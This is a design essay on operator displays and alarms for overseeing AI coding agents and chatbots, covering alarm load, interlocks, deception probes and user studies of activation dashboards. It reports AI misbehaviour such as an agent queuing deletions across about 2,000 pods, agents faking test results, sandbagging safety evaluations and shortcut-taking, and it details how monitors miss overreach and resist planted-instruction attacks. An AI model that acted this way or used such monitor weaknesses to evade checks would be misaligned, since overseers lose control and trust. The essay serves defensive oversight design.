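Passi argued in 2025 that effective oversight is incompatible with an obvious response to inattentive approvals, which is to show operators more of what the agent is doing. In this approach to transparency, systems display their own processing on their own terms. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives an example. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log for this one simple question ran to 7,230 words, which takes half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A reader who finished it might still not know why an agent chose a particular tool or relied on another agent's answer.

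Watching live is harder, because the plan and the context change while the operator reads. Passi and Singh say this is partly because designers show what the system can easily supply, such as a scrolling list of tool calls, instead of what the operator needs to notice, such as the agent keeping a false result from one of those tools. They call for "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning the few cues that let a person recognise a failure in time to act.

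Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory includes an example of such a cue. An agent had to work out when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, checked a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if one line did not rise as the other fell, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He could see this in seconds without reading any code.

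But even a well-chosen cue can miss errors, as work at the same laboratory shows. If the agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one, every label can shift by one video frame while the plot still looks right. In another task, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of flies but used the speed of a single fly instead. Its answer happened to fall within the accepted range, and the team found the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked.

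The arguments against showing operators every internal state do not justify discarding the record. Operators need a few cues chosen from known failures, but investigators need the full log to examine failures that nobody predicted.

### Converting alarms to hours

Alarm load is easier to judge in hours of work than in number of alarms. At ten minutes each, 209 alarms a day take about 35 hours, which would occupy more than four people on eight-hour shifts. Nineteen alarms a day take about three hours. Even if one person worked around the clock, 209 alarms a day would add 11 hours of backlog every day, with true alarms queued among the false ones.

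The two-check system also misses about one more dangerous session every two days than the probe alone. Catching those sessions by investigating every probe alarm would take an extra 32 hours a day, or about 70 hours for each additional dangerous session caught. That could be worthwhile if the harm were severe enough, but only if the extra work didn't make the reviewers less careful.

Ten minutes per alarm is an assumption, which the designer should replace with a measured time. If the operator had to read a log as long as Magentic-One's for every alarm, 19 alarms would take nearly ten hours. If the two checks' errors were correlated at 0.28, the operator would get about 140 alarms a day, or 23 hours' work at ten minutes each.

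A designer can also start from the time operators have. An operator who can spend two hours a day on alarms can investigate 12 at ten minutes each. If the system produces more, operators will decide for themselves which alarms to ignore unless the designer improves the second check, shortens the investigation, adds people or accepts more misses.

### Rules for cutting the load

Every alarm should have a defined response. Before adding an alarm, the designer writes down what the operator will do, how long they have to do it, and what happens if nobody responds. "Billing instruction missing from summary" qualifies as an alarm because the developer can add a rule that protects the folder before the next deletion. If the developer would do nothing about "Context 90% full", it belongs on the display as an indicator, if at all.

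If the response to an alarm is always the same, software should carry it out. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually tries a safer way without anyone being interrupted. According to Anthropic, a closer second check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share missed in a small set of real overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Only the user knows whether they meant to allow that, so it is worth interrupting them to ask.

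Related alarms should be combined into one. If a crashed service stops the monitors on 20 agents, the operator should see "Monitoring down for 20 agents" once, with a list underneath. Repeated alarms from one session should update a single entry, such as "Possible false report, 6 steps since 14:05". The count should stay visible because a spreading problem may need a different response. Approvals can also be grouped. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. This works for edits the operator can undo, but not for permanent deletions.

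Standing alarms, which stay on for hours or days, should be removed. ISA-18.2 recommends fewer than five of them on any day, and a plan to deal with each. An alarm usually stays on because nobody has fixed the fault or because the condition is normal for the work. If a developer knowingly runs a documentation task without the safety monitor, an unobtrusive "Monitor off" label can replace the alarm until the agent starts a different task. A reading that hovers around its threshold also switches an alarm on and off repeatedly. Starting the alarm at 0.8 and clearing it only below 0.6, for example, prevents most of this.

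Each of these changes can hide a real danger, so the designer should test it first by replaying past incidents and known true alarms. The software should also log every alarm it groups, silences or handles automatically. If operators later find that a silenced alarm came from a dangerous session, they can restore it and remove another that has never led anyone to act.

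## Choosing the final set of indicators

Once the designer knows how many alarms operators can handle, they assign each candidate state one of five treatments: display it constantly, display it on request, attach an alarm, attach an interlock or leave it hidden. The choice depends on how fast harm follows, whether human judgement can help, how valid the reading is and how often the state changes.

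| Treatment | How fast harm follows | What a person can add | Validity needed | How often the state changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Faster than a person can respond | Permission to go ahead, once the software has stopped the action | High, unless a wrong block costs little | Any rate |
| Alarm | Soon, but with time for a response | A decision that software cannot make | Enough for operators to keep responding | Rarely |
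| Always visible | Later, or only in combination with other facts | Context for many decisions | High, because operators seldom check a label | A few times a session |
| Shown on request | Slowly, or after the agent hands over its work | Interpretation during a review | Moderate, with the limits stated | Often or gradually |

The fifth treatment, "not shown", applies when a state changes no decision, or when a reading fails its validity checks or would itself do harm. A poor reading is withheld even if the danger it concerns is serious, because operators who act on it will often be wrong.

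Inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use a similar test for interlocks. Their guidance, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), calls for safety systems to start automatically in fast-acting faults, typically those that develop in under 30 minutes. ONR's premise is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. It did not derive the 30-minute figure from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. ONR accepts a faster human response in simple cases. For example, a crane driver is already at the controls, has few faults to tell apart and always responds by stopping the crane.

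An agent's designer can measure how long operators take to respond instead of borrowing ONR's figure. Suppose a developer in a meeting needs nine minutes, with six to notice a message, two to understand it and one to act. If the agent has lost the billing instruction and will reach the folder in two minutes, the developer needs an interlock. If the deletion is an hour away, an alarm is enough. A developer at the keyboard with a working stop button is more like the crane driver.

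Human review is most useful when software cannot determine what the user wanted, or when someone has to accept a risk. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore recommends it where judgement materially affects the safety or usefulness of the outcome, and lets routine work continue. For example, only the developer knows whether "tidy up" includes the old test data, but the software can block an agent from sending passwords to an unknown server without asking anyone.

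The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance from the US aviation regulator, ranks cockpit alerts by how urgently the crew must know and respond, and puts less urgent information where the crew regularly looks. Conditions that the crew doesn't need to know about should not produce an alert. For example, a sensor failure may not need an alert if there are other sensors, but it does if that sensor was the only one. By the same reasoning, the operators' display could change a label when an agent loses one of two safety monitors, but should raise an alarm when it loses its only one.

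Nuclear control rooms also have precedents for the "always visible" and "shown on request" treatments. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1984) required a continuous, concise display of the variables for five critical safety functions, including core cooling. When NRC staff reviewed a later control room design, they also wanted a full range of measurements and trends available on request, and an automatic indication when a safety system was bypassed.

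*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates three conditions for successful monitoring: the information is available, the overseer notices it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. A state shown on request is available, but the operator has to think to look for it. Showing a state on request is therefore a poor way to reveal that the agent has lost an instruction, since the agent's competent work gives the operator no reason to look.

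### What an alarm is worth

A designer can estimate the daily value of an alarm, compared with having none, as

V = N·p·d·a·L − N·[p·d + (1 − p)·f]·c

where:

- N is the number of sessions a day
- p is the frequency of the dangerous state, as a share of sessions
- d is the detection rate, the share of dangerous sessions that set off the alarm
- a is the chance that the operator acts in time after a true alarm
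- L is the loss avoided each time they do
- f is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless sessions that set off the alarm
- c is the cost of reviewing one alarm

The first part of the formula is the loss that operators prevent. The second is the cost of reviewing every alarm, true or false.

The figures that follow are illustrative. The company from the earlier examples has 20,000 sessions a day, and one in 2,000 is dangerous. Suppose L = $5,000 and c = $20, which is ten minutes of work at $120 an hour. The probe has d = 0.9 and f = 0.01. Adding a second check with independent errors changes these to d = 0.855 and f = 0.0005.

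| Alarm | a | Loss avoided a day | Cost of reviews a day | Value a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0.5 | $22,500 | $4,180 | About $18,300 |
| Probe alone, tired operators | 0.1 | $4,500 | $4,180 | About $320 |
| Probe and second check | 0.5 | $21,400 | $370 | About $21,000 |
| Probe and second check, tired operators | 0.1 | $4,300 | $370 | About $3,900 |

If operators respond equally well to both systems, the second check is worth only about $2,700 a day. But 209 alarms are much more likely to tire them than 19. If the probe alone would reduce a to 0.1 and the second check keeps it at 0.5, the second check is worth over $20,000 a day.

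The value a is the hardest to estimate. The refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts give a rough range. At the early-session rate of 0.17, the probe alone would be worth about $3,500 a day, and at the late-session rate of 0.05 it would lose about $1,900 a day. People may respond better to an alarm that is rarer than a permission prompt and comes with evidence.

The result also depends on a guess about how often dangerous sessions occur, and on how correlated the two checks' errors are. If dangerous sessions were ten times rarer, the probe alone would lose about $1,800 a day even with a = 0.5, while the probe with the second check would still be worth about $1,900. If the two checks' errors had a correlation of 0.28, the combination would be worth about $18,600 at the original frequency, hardly more than the probe alone.

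The same formula can compare an alarm with an interlock. An interlock acts immediately, so a is close to 1 if stopping the session always prevents the loss. The cost of a stop replaces the $20 review. With both checks, the interlock is worth more than the alarm if the average stop costs less than about $1,170. With the probe alone, which would stop 209 sessions a day, the limit is about $130. A more valid reading therefore justifies an interlock even when stops cost more.

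A valuable alarm can still leave most of the risk. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classifies alarms against major industrial accidents by how much they reduce the risk. An alarm that reduces it by more than a factor of ten counts as a safety instrumented system and must meet stricter requirements. In the first row of the table, operators prevent 4.5 of 10 losses, which reduces the risk by a factor of only 1.8. That may be acceptable when each loss is $5,000, but not when one could be the loss of the only copy of the customer database.

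### The ten candidates ranked for a coding agent

The table applies the tests to the developer with the billing folder. The order is a judgement about what to build first.

| Rank | State | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pending irreversible actions | Interlock, which the developer can release | A deletion can finish before anyone responds. Software can hold a command, but only the developer knows whether they meant it |
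| 2 | Scope of authority | Always visible | Software can read the permissions exactly, and the developer can narrow them before any harm |
| 3 | Mode | Always visible | It changes a few times a session and affects nearly every other decision |
| 4 | Monitoring status | Always visible, with an alarm if the only monitor stops | An absence of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor is running |
| 5 | Lost instructions | Alarm, with an interlock if a deletion is imminent | The agent's work gives no hint of the loss, and the developer can still add a rule |
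| 6 | Deceptive intent | Alarm after a second check, or not shown until someone has tested the reading on this agent | Settings cannot reveal it, but most probe alarms would be false |
| 7 | Shortcut-taking | Shown on request, beside the test results | Harm usually waits until someone accepts the code, and the developer can judge whether the original test was wrong |
| 8 | Uncertainty | Shown on request | It can change with every sentence, and a probe may confuse the agent's confidence with whether a statement is true |
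| 9 | Drift in character | Shown on request | It builds up slowly, and a record of behaviour may reveal it without a probe |
| 10 | Belief that it is being tested | Not shown to the developer | It changes none of their decisions, though whoever evaluates the agent may need it |

The first five rely mainly on software readings. Three of them give the developer permanent labels, few enough to take in at a glance for one agent.

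The interlock, ranked first, has to be narrow, or it will become another stream of approval requests. Claude Code's auto mode does not check most edits in the project folder, because developers can review them through version control, which records every change. Anthropic reserves the check for actions that could do real damage. In one internal session, it stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 pods, the units that run programs on a computing cluster. Claude had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

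An interlock also needs information about what a command would destroy, because a command that is harmless in a clean repository may destroy a day's work in one with unsaved changes. Anthropic now gives the reviewing model the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work.

Some indicators' ranks depend on how the agent is deployed. Shortcut-taking ranks seventh because a person reviews the code before using it. If the agent can merge its own code, shortcuts can cause harm before anyone reviews them, so a change to the test files should block the merge. When a person does review the code, it matters when they see each indicator. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) proposes an interface that shows developers how an agent's changes affect a project's structure while they are evaluating or redirecting the work. Similarly, a list of altered tests is most useful next to the claim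 that all tests passed.

### Why a companion chatbot needs a different set

A companion chatbot, which people talk to for company, usually has nothing to delete, so pending actions and scope of authority matter much less. The harm comes from the conversation itself, often gradually, so drift in character moves from ninth place to first. Karny and colleagues limited their set to six traits to avoid overwhelming users. They chose four of them (empathy, toxicity, romanticness and sycophancy) for their relevance to psychological safety, especially with companion chatbots. The other two, sophistication and roboticness, describe style.

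Romanticness is a reasonable candidate for a permanent indicator. It can rise over many turns, and a user who notices can change the subject or end the chat. In the simulated conversations with an ordinary assistant prompt, messages meant to elicit it raised its score by 0.37. Sycophancy may matter more to users, but its score barely rose in that test. It should stay off the display until a better test supports including it.

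The chatbot may also need to track the network's estimate of the user's age, which isn't among the coding agent's ten states. If a well-tested reading indicates that the user is a child, software could stop a romantic role-play and ask for proof of age. A mistaken block would briefly delay an adult, whereas an alarm would leave a child to decide whether to stop.

### What matters most?

These two cases partly explain a disagreement about which states should take priority. Viégas and Wattenberg put the system's models of the user and of itself first because they expected both to matter in most sufficiently complicated systems. They cite a 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user "You have not been a good user" and called itself "a good Bing". If a feature in the network represented such a negative judgement of the user, they wanted the display to highlight it, as a car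 does with low fuel.

Seeing the system's model of its user would have helped the person talking to Bing. Nearly every system has such a model, but it isn't useful in every display. A coding agent's low opinion of the developer doesn't affect which commands the developer should approve, unless it also affects the agent's work.

Karny and colleagues prioritize character traits because a chatbot's disposition can change while its tone stays the same. A model may, for example, have become inclined to go along with a user's prejudice without this showing in its reply. The argument is persuasive for long personal conversations. In a coding session, many effects of a change in character show up in the log and the tests, though flattery about a bad design could go unnoticed in both.

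The case for showing operational state (settings, permissions and anything else the software can report) comes from how agents fail in use. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does between points of human involvement, as well as on the model. The same model can fail differently on the same task when configured differently. However, their incident reports contain little evidence about activations, so they are not enough to conclude that internal states matter less than operational state.

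Some designers already build displays entirely from operational state. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting what agents are doing, includes an example dashboard that shows the health, task and last signal of 12 agents, starting with the agents that most need attention. The first agent listed has stopped responding, and its last known task is marked as out of date. An operator could use this dashboard to find a stalled agent quickly, but not to find one that keeps reporting on time with false results.

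That gap is the main argument for putting signs of deception first. Operators rely on an agent's reports when they decide what to check, so a false report can direct their attention away from the problem. Viégas and Wattenberg add that a reading of internal state gives people information that even a very capable system may not easily have.

Blocking dangerous actions deals with many of these cases without reading the agent's intent. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, planted instructions hijack it, or it has a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not see the fourth reason in practice. Its defence in all four cases is to block the action.

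Blocking works only if the harm is an action that software can recognise. It would not catch an agent that falsely says it couldn't find a proper fix, or one that deliberately does weak work on a safety evaluation. For the coding agent, operational state comes first because the readings are accurate and the developer can act on them before harm occurs. For an agent that mainly produces claims that are hard to check, signs of deception could come first, provided that someone has a valid way to measure them.

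### Should people see the activation readings at all?

Another option is to send activation readings to automated monitors instead of people. The best evidence for this is again Anthropic's experiment, in which the automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than people did and performed equally well in short and long sessions. Software can also examine a score at every token, which no person could do.

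Human review can also give false reassurance. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites Green's study of 41 oversight policies, which concluded that the policies legitimise algorithmic systems by relying on checks that people cannot perform. When something goes wrong, the frontline supervisor takes the blame despite having had no control.

An automated monitor may also be harder to persuade. Claude Code's reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. A probe has a similar advantage, because its score doesn't depend on whether an explanation sounds convincing. Attacks can still succeed against both. After Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks and Anthropic strengthened it, the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

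In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is limited evidence that the check works, because Anthropic's latest models had resisted all but 0.09% of attacks on average without the extra safeguards.

None of this compares a monitor with people who have a well-designed alarm and the evidence behind it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the person "can independently see into the loop", which is a reason to keep people informed. If a monitor handles every ordinary case, operators get only the cases it couldn't resolve, and they have had less practice. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

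The reply is a good argument for informing people, but they can be informed without watching raw scores. The monitor can read the scores continuously and give the operator its verdict, the relevant part of the log and a list of what it has blocked. Investigators can open the scores on request. This gives operators something they can check independently, without having to interpret a number that changes with every token.

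Operators also need to keep the power to stop the agent. According to *The Law of Stop*, the stop-button provision in Article 14 is the only part of the EU's AI Act that requires systems to be built so that they can be halted. ONR recommends that plant operators be able to start a safety system early, but not cancel one that is responding correctly. Claude Code has a partial equivalent in auto mode, where the reviewing model never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

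### Readings that should stay off the screen

A reading can be valid and useful but still wrong to show. Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of the user's inferred gender, which may affect an AI's advice about clothes. Automated guesses about gender cause many problems, and a permanent label would repeat a wrong guess throughout the conversation. Another of their examples is a coding assistant's estimate of the developer's skill, which might reassure one developer and insult another. They suggest judging such readings by the questions in an old saying about speech: "Is it true? Is it necessary? Is it kind?"

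A coding agent's estimate of a developer's skill would do more damage if shown to a manager than if shown only to the developer. The manager might use it to judge the developer, although nobody had tested it for that purpose. The agent's display should therefore not show one person's inferred traits to another person.

Hiding an estimate about a user doesn't stop the network from using it. An agent that treats someone as a beginner may explain more and suggest simpler designs, and an agent that has guessed a user's gender may give biased advice. Showing such estimates can expose the bias, as it did with Chen and colleagues' dashboard. The display should therefore let people see the estimates about themselves on request and correct them.

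The display can often offer a choice about the agent's behaviour instead of a label describing the user. A setting such as "Explanations: detailed" lets developers control what the agent does without judging their ability. An agent giving clothing advice can start by asking what the person likes to wear. Auditors can check for bias by comparing the agent's behaviour across many users, which doesn't require a gender label on anyone's screen.

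Some readings could help an attacker. Viégas and Wattenberg considered the objection that a malicious user could watch the display while pushing a chatbot towards harmful output. They thought the benefits would probably outweigh this risk, and compared the display to a speedometer, which may tempt some drivers to speed but makes driving safer overall. The comparison is weaker for a probe that detects attacks, because attackers could use a live score to see which rewording had worked. The security team should have that score, and the user should see only whether the software allowed the request.

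The agent shouldn't see its own readings. If an operator pastes "deception score: high" into the conversation, the agent could use that to adjust its answers. Viégas and Wattenberg suggested a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions. Software can enforce part of that norm by keeping the readings in a separate channel and out of any log the agent can open.

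## Drawing the readings so that operators understand them

After choosing the indicators, the designer has to decide how to draw them. A deception reading could be a number, a needle on a dial, a coloured word or a line plotted over time, and the choice would affect what the operator notices and how much they believe it.

Three studies have tested displays of activation readings, all with people using chatbots. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed people a chatbot's guesses about them on a dashboard called TalkTuner. *Neural Transparency* showed people who were designing a chatbot a prediction of its character. The same team, Karny and colleagues, later showed how that character changed during a conversation. Older research on cockpits and charts covers some of what these studies did not test.

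### Numbers, bars, categories and trends

The best format depends on what the operator will do with the reading. Modes have only a few possible values, so words suit them. The time left to cancel a deletion needs a number. A bar or dial lets the operator quickly check whether a value is near its limit. Drift in character needs a line graph over time, because a single value can't show the direction of the drift.

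Karny and colleagues concluded that no single picture could show both the current state and its history. Their interface has a "sunburst", a ring of wedges that lengthen as each trait gets stronger, and a panel below it that plots one trait turn by turn. Clicking a point on the plot restores the sunburst for that turn and scrolls the chat to the message that caused the change.

They chose a ring partly because a list draws attention to whatever is at the top, and partly because a ring's outline gives an instant impression of the whole character. That works for one chatbot, but an operator comparing 20 agents would do better with bars that start from the same line. In experiments published in 1984, William Cleveland and Robert McGill found that people judge values more accurately from positions on a common scale than from angles or unaligned lengths.

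Decimals can suggest more precision than a reading has. An operator who sees "Deception 0.67" change to "0.72" will think something has happened, but rescaling the same activations differently can produce that change. It is safer to show the reading as one of two or three bands, each with its own operator response.

### Levels and changes

People often miss a change when several things on a screen change together, which psychologists call change blindness. Airline pilots miss many mode changes even when a box appears around the new mode. To counter this, Karny and colleagues' interface finds the trait that has changed most since the previous turn and marks it in five ways, including a pulsing outline and a "Behavioral Swing" message in the chat.

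This rule would work badly for an agent because some trait always changes most, so the interface would mark a change at every turn, however small. It can also miss slow drift. A trait that rises by 0.05 a turn gains 0.6 over 12 turns, perhaps without ever being the one that changes most. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their cues cover only the most recent change. An agent's display could mark a change only when it exceeds the normal variation in harmless sessions, and compare the current value with both the previous step and the start of the session.

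A display that never updates can also mislead people. One participant, who saw only the scores from before the conversation, said they had used the chart to guide their ratings. They rated the chatbot mildly sycophantic at the end, although its score had been far towards the opposite end of the scale on 10 of 13 turns. The display should therefore show when each reading was taken.

### Showing what is uncertain

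TalkTuner put a percentage beside each guess and began every conversation with "unknown", which prevents people from mistaking missing evidence for a low reading. The percentage is harder to justify, because operators can take "90% confident" to mean right nine times in ten only if somebody has checked this on similar conversations. Chen and colleagues' best probes were 94 to 98% accurate on artificial conversations, but with real participants their accuracy for age, gender and education averaged 78% after six turns.

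People often understand counts more easily than percentages. In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people more often worked out how likely a condition was after a positive test when they saw counts instead of percentages. For the company's highest alarm band, the display could show "About 7 in 10 alarms at this level are true", once testers had confirmed that figure.

Shading can separate evidence from estimates. *Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen for people who run coding agents on many projects. When an agent finishes some work, it files a "receipt" with the result and the supporting files. The software checks that the files are in the project and unchanged, then adds the work to a dark progress bar. Older estimates appear in a lighter shade, with their date. One sample project is 58.4% complete, with 47 percentage points backed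 by receipts and 11.4 estimated.

An operator's display could use dark marks for settings that the software enforces and light marks for estimates from a probe. The receipt check confirms only that a file exists and hasn't changed, so an agent could attach a genuine file to a false claim about what the file shows. A dark mark that relies on this check still depends partly on the agent describing the file accurately.

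### Colour and the quiet cockpit

Many airliners follow a "dark cockpit" principle: panel lights stay off while everything is normal, so a light means something needs attention. Red is for warnings that need an immediate response, and amber is for less urgent cautions. People can pick out one coloured item among grey ones almost without searching, but they lose this advantage when everything is coloured.

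Karny and colleagues' sunburst chart has a green sector for desirable traits, a red one for potentially harmful traits and a grey one for style. The red sector is there even when nothing is wrong. The chart helps someone studying a chatbot's character, but operators who always saw red on their screens would learn to ignore it.

In a dark cockpit, lamps stay off when everything is normal, so a dark panel could also mean that the lamps are broken. Pilots can check the lamps by pressing a button that lights them all. People are also slow to notice that something has gone missing, as Sarter and Woods found. An agent's display should therefore keep normal states visible in small grey text.

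About one man in 12 has some form of red-green colour blindness, so coloured readings also need text labels. The sample dashboard in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* labels every coloured state and remains readable in greyscale.

### Labels that sound human

Karny and colleagues' display uses "honest" as the opposite of "sycophantic", but a chatbot that doesn't flatter people can still say false things. If an agent reports that all tests pass and the screen shows "Honest: 0.74" beside the report, the operator could reasonably take the score as support for the report, even though it measures only a lack of flattery. The label "Low flattery" would avoid this mistake.

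Comparing an AI to a person can also reassure people without good reason. One TalkTuner participant compared the chatbot's guesses to the assumptions people make about each other, and called this "very reassuring". Viégas and Wattenberg wanted displays that look like machine parts, but they didn't settle which words to use. They noted that research on human-like interfaces has found both good and bad effects, and that avoiding human terms for a chatbot could be cumbersome. A clumsy label such as "resembles known false reports" is acceptable on an operator's screen, because the screen isn't a conversation.

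### TalkTuner: showing people what a chatbot assumes about them

Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner with 19 people, most of them students or researchers. The participants asked a chatbot for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They did one task in an ordinary chat window, another with the dashboard added, and the third with both the dashboard and its controls. The controls let them set an attribute such as gender. The software then shifted the model's activations in that direction, and the chatbot answered again.

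Nearly half the participants found biased answers this way. One had asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. The researchers had not anticipated some of these biases, which is a good reason to let users experiment.

The dashboard's guesses about users were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, averaged over all turns. But a guess that was wrong about the user could still accurately reflect the model's internal state. For example, the dashboard showed one man as female, and the chatbot was recommending dresses to him.

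The same can happen with an agent. If a probe indicates that deletion is approved when the developer has approved nothing, the reading is wrong about the developer but may correctly predict what the agent will do. The label should therefore be "Agent treats deletion as approved". The developer should then remove the agent's permission to delete rather than shift its activations, as TalkTuner's controls did.

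Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's guesses about them (6.11 on a 7-point scale), although five found the guesses uncomfortable. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its guesses were right. This is a weak reason to trust its advice, since a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still plan a bad trip.

*Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes a 2025 workshop at Harvard where some participants also criticized the dashboard. They thought that certain probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that simple interfaces can obscure a complex system. The first criticism is plausible for TalkTuner, because its training conversations came from language models playing users of a given age, gender or class.

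### Neural Transparency: a popular display with little effect

In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot. They predicted how strongly it would show each trait, then chatted with it for 10 minutes and could revise the instructions as they went. Forty-two of them saw a sunburst chart of the predicted traits before chatting, and the rest saw only a list of definitions.

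People misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores showed. The researchers interpreted this as people being optimistic about their own designs.

The size of these errors is uncertain, because the ratings and scores may not share a scale. A full score meant matching the highest value the researchers had obtained from prompts written to maximise the trait, but a participant who gave 10 out of 10 may have meant something else. People's predictions did rise and fall with the scores for all 15 traits, so they had some idea of what their instructions would do. Some scores were also poor measures of their traits. The hallucination score had an R² of only 0.34 in the researchers' own validation.

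People who saw the sunburst and people who did not built chatbots with similar traits. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 versions of their instructions on average, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and were no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour.

They did report more trust in the chatbot afterwards, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 (p = 0.042). But this was the only significant difference among ten questionnaire comparisons, and the change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437). The evidence that the display raised trust is therefore weak. If it did, that would be a concern, because the results showed no other reason for people to trust the chatbot more.

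People who saw the sunburst rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and wanted to use it again. A designer who relied on such ratings would have judged the display a success.

### The 246-person study

Karny and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2026 with 246 people in the United States. Each took part in two sessions, one with a conventional assistant and one with a bolder chatbot that would play any character. In each session, they read the chatbot's instructions, predicted six of its traits on a scale from −10 to +10, chatted freely for 10 minutes and rated the traits again.

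Nobody had a display in the first session, which gave the researchers a baseline. In the second, they randomly assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to a fixed sunburst based on the chatbot's instructions, and 80 to an interface that updated at every turn. The updating interface also had the history panel and the cues for sudden changes, so the researchers can't tell which part helped.

The main measure was the gap between a person's final ratings and the average trait scores during the conversation, combined across the six traits. A smaller gap counted as better understanding. People with either display had smaller gaps than people with none (d = −0.36, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations), and gaps were smaller with the updating display than with the fixed one (d = −0.32, p = 0.037). The effect of having a display was modest. If the gaps follow bell curves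 of equal width, a random person with a display would have a smaller gap than a random person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if displays had no effect.

The benefit was mainly with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores varied more. This fits the idea that a live display is most useful when the state changes often.

People without a display also became more confident that they could predict the chatbot. Their rating of this ability rose by 0.41 points on a 7-point scale, while the groups with displays showed no significant increase. Karny and colleagues suggest that the display tempered overconfidence. This is plausible, but a significant rise in one group and none in the others is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between groups.

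The fixed display was clearer to its users, who rated it 1.15 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 0.60 for the updating one (d = −0.32, p = 0.044). The two displays had about the same overall ratings for practicality. People checked the updating display more often, which is fine for someone watching one conversation but could be a problem for an operator with 20 agents.

### What the study counts as accurate

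All these results depend on the trait scores being correct. The participant who read kind replies gave empathy the top rating, but the average score was −0.38. That disagreement produces a combined error of √(1.38²/6) = 0.56, even if the other five ratings match the scores perfectly. Average errors in the first session were only 0.64 to 0.69, so a faulty score for one trait could make a perceptive person look inaccurate.

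The task's wording adds to the problem. Participants were supposed to pay attention to the chatbot's personality, but the final question asked for the "activation level" of each trait. Participants who described the replies they read may have answered a different question from the one the researchers scored.

In the first session, people who had no display gave ratings that were further from the scores after the conversation than before it. For the role-playing chatbot, the average error rose from 0.63 to 0.71. Karny and colleagues conclude that text alone doesn't reveal the model's underlying behaviour. But people had just seen 10 minutes of that behaviour, and the scores may not have described it well.

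Participants with displays also saw the scores that the researchers later used to grade them. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, so they couldn't just copy one picture. One result gives this some support. If participants had copied the last sunburst, the updating group should have come closer to the final scores than the fixed group, but the difference was not significant. Still, someone who watched the scores throughout could form a rough average without learning anything about how the chatbot behaves.

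Showing one group the scores from somebody else's conversation would separate these explanations. If their ratings moved just as far towards the wrong scores, the display would be persuading people instead of informing them. Until someone runs such a test, the study shows that ordinary people can read a sunburst and use it in their judgments, but not that they understood the chatbot better.

The participants also had much less to do than an operator. They watched one chatbot for 10 minutes, had no other work, and never had to stop anything.

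### Evidence from people running several agents

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, studied a situation closer to an operator's. Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects with several coding agents, once with ordinary tools and once with ParallelPilot added. The tool helped them plan the work and gave each agent a card on a dashboard. The card was blue while the agent worked, blinked yellow when the agent needed an answer, and turned green when the agent finished.

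Developers completed an average of 5.69 of six tasks with ParallelPilot and 4.19 without it. Their average rating of how well they noticed agents that had finished or needed their attention was also higher with ParallelPilot, at 6.19 out of 7 compared with 3.63. The planning tool probably accounts for some of the extra work completed, but the improvement in noticing is consistent with the dashboard's purpose.

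The developers' sense of control hardly changed, and neither did their success in redirecting agents. Several said that checking each agent by hand had helped them remember what it was doing, and one described the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". Long and colleagues therefore recommend making it easy for developers to go back from the overview to the code and other evidence.

### A screen for twenty coding agents

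Nobody has tested the layout below. ParallelPilot's users ran about three agents at their busiest, so its results may not hold for 20. Ye and colleagues use a display every day that fits 36 projects on a laptop screen, one per line, but they have not yet compared it with an ordinary table. Twenty rows should leave room for a short list above them.

The table shows what an operator might see at 14:05.

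| Part of the screen | Example |
|---|---|
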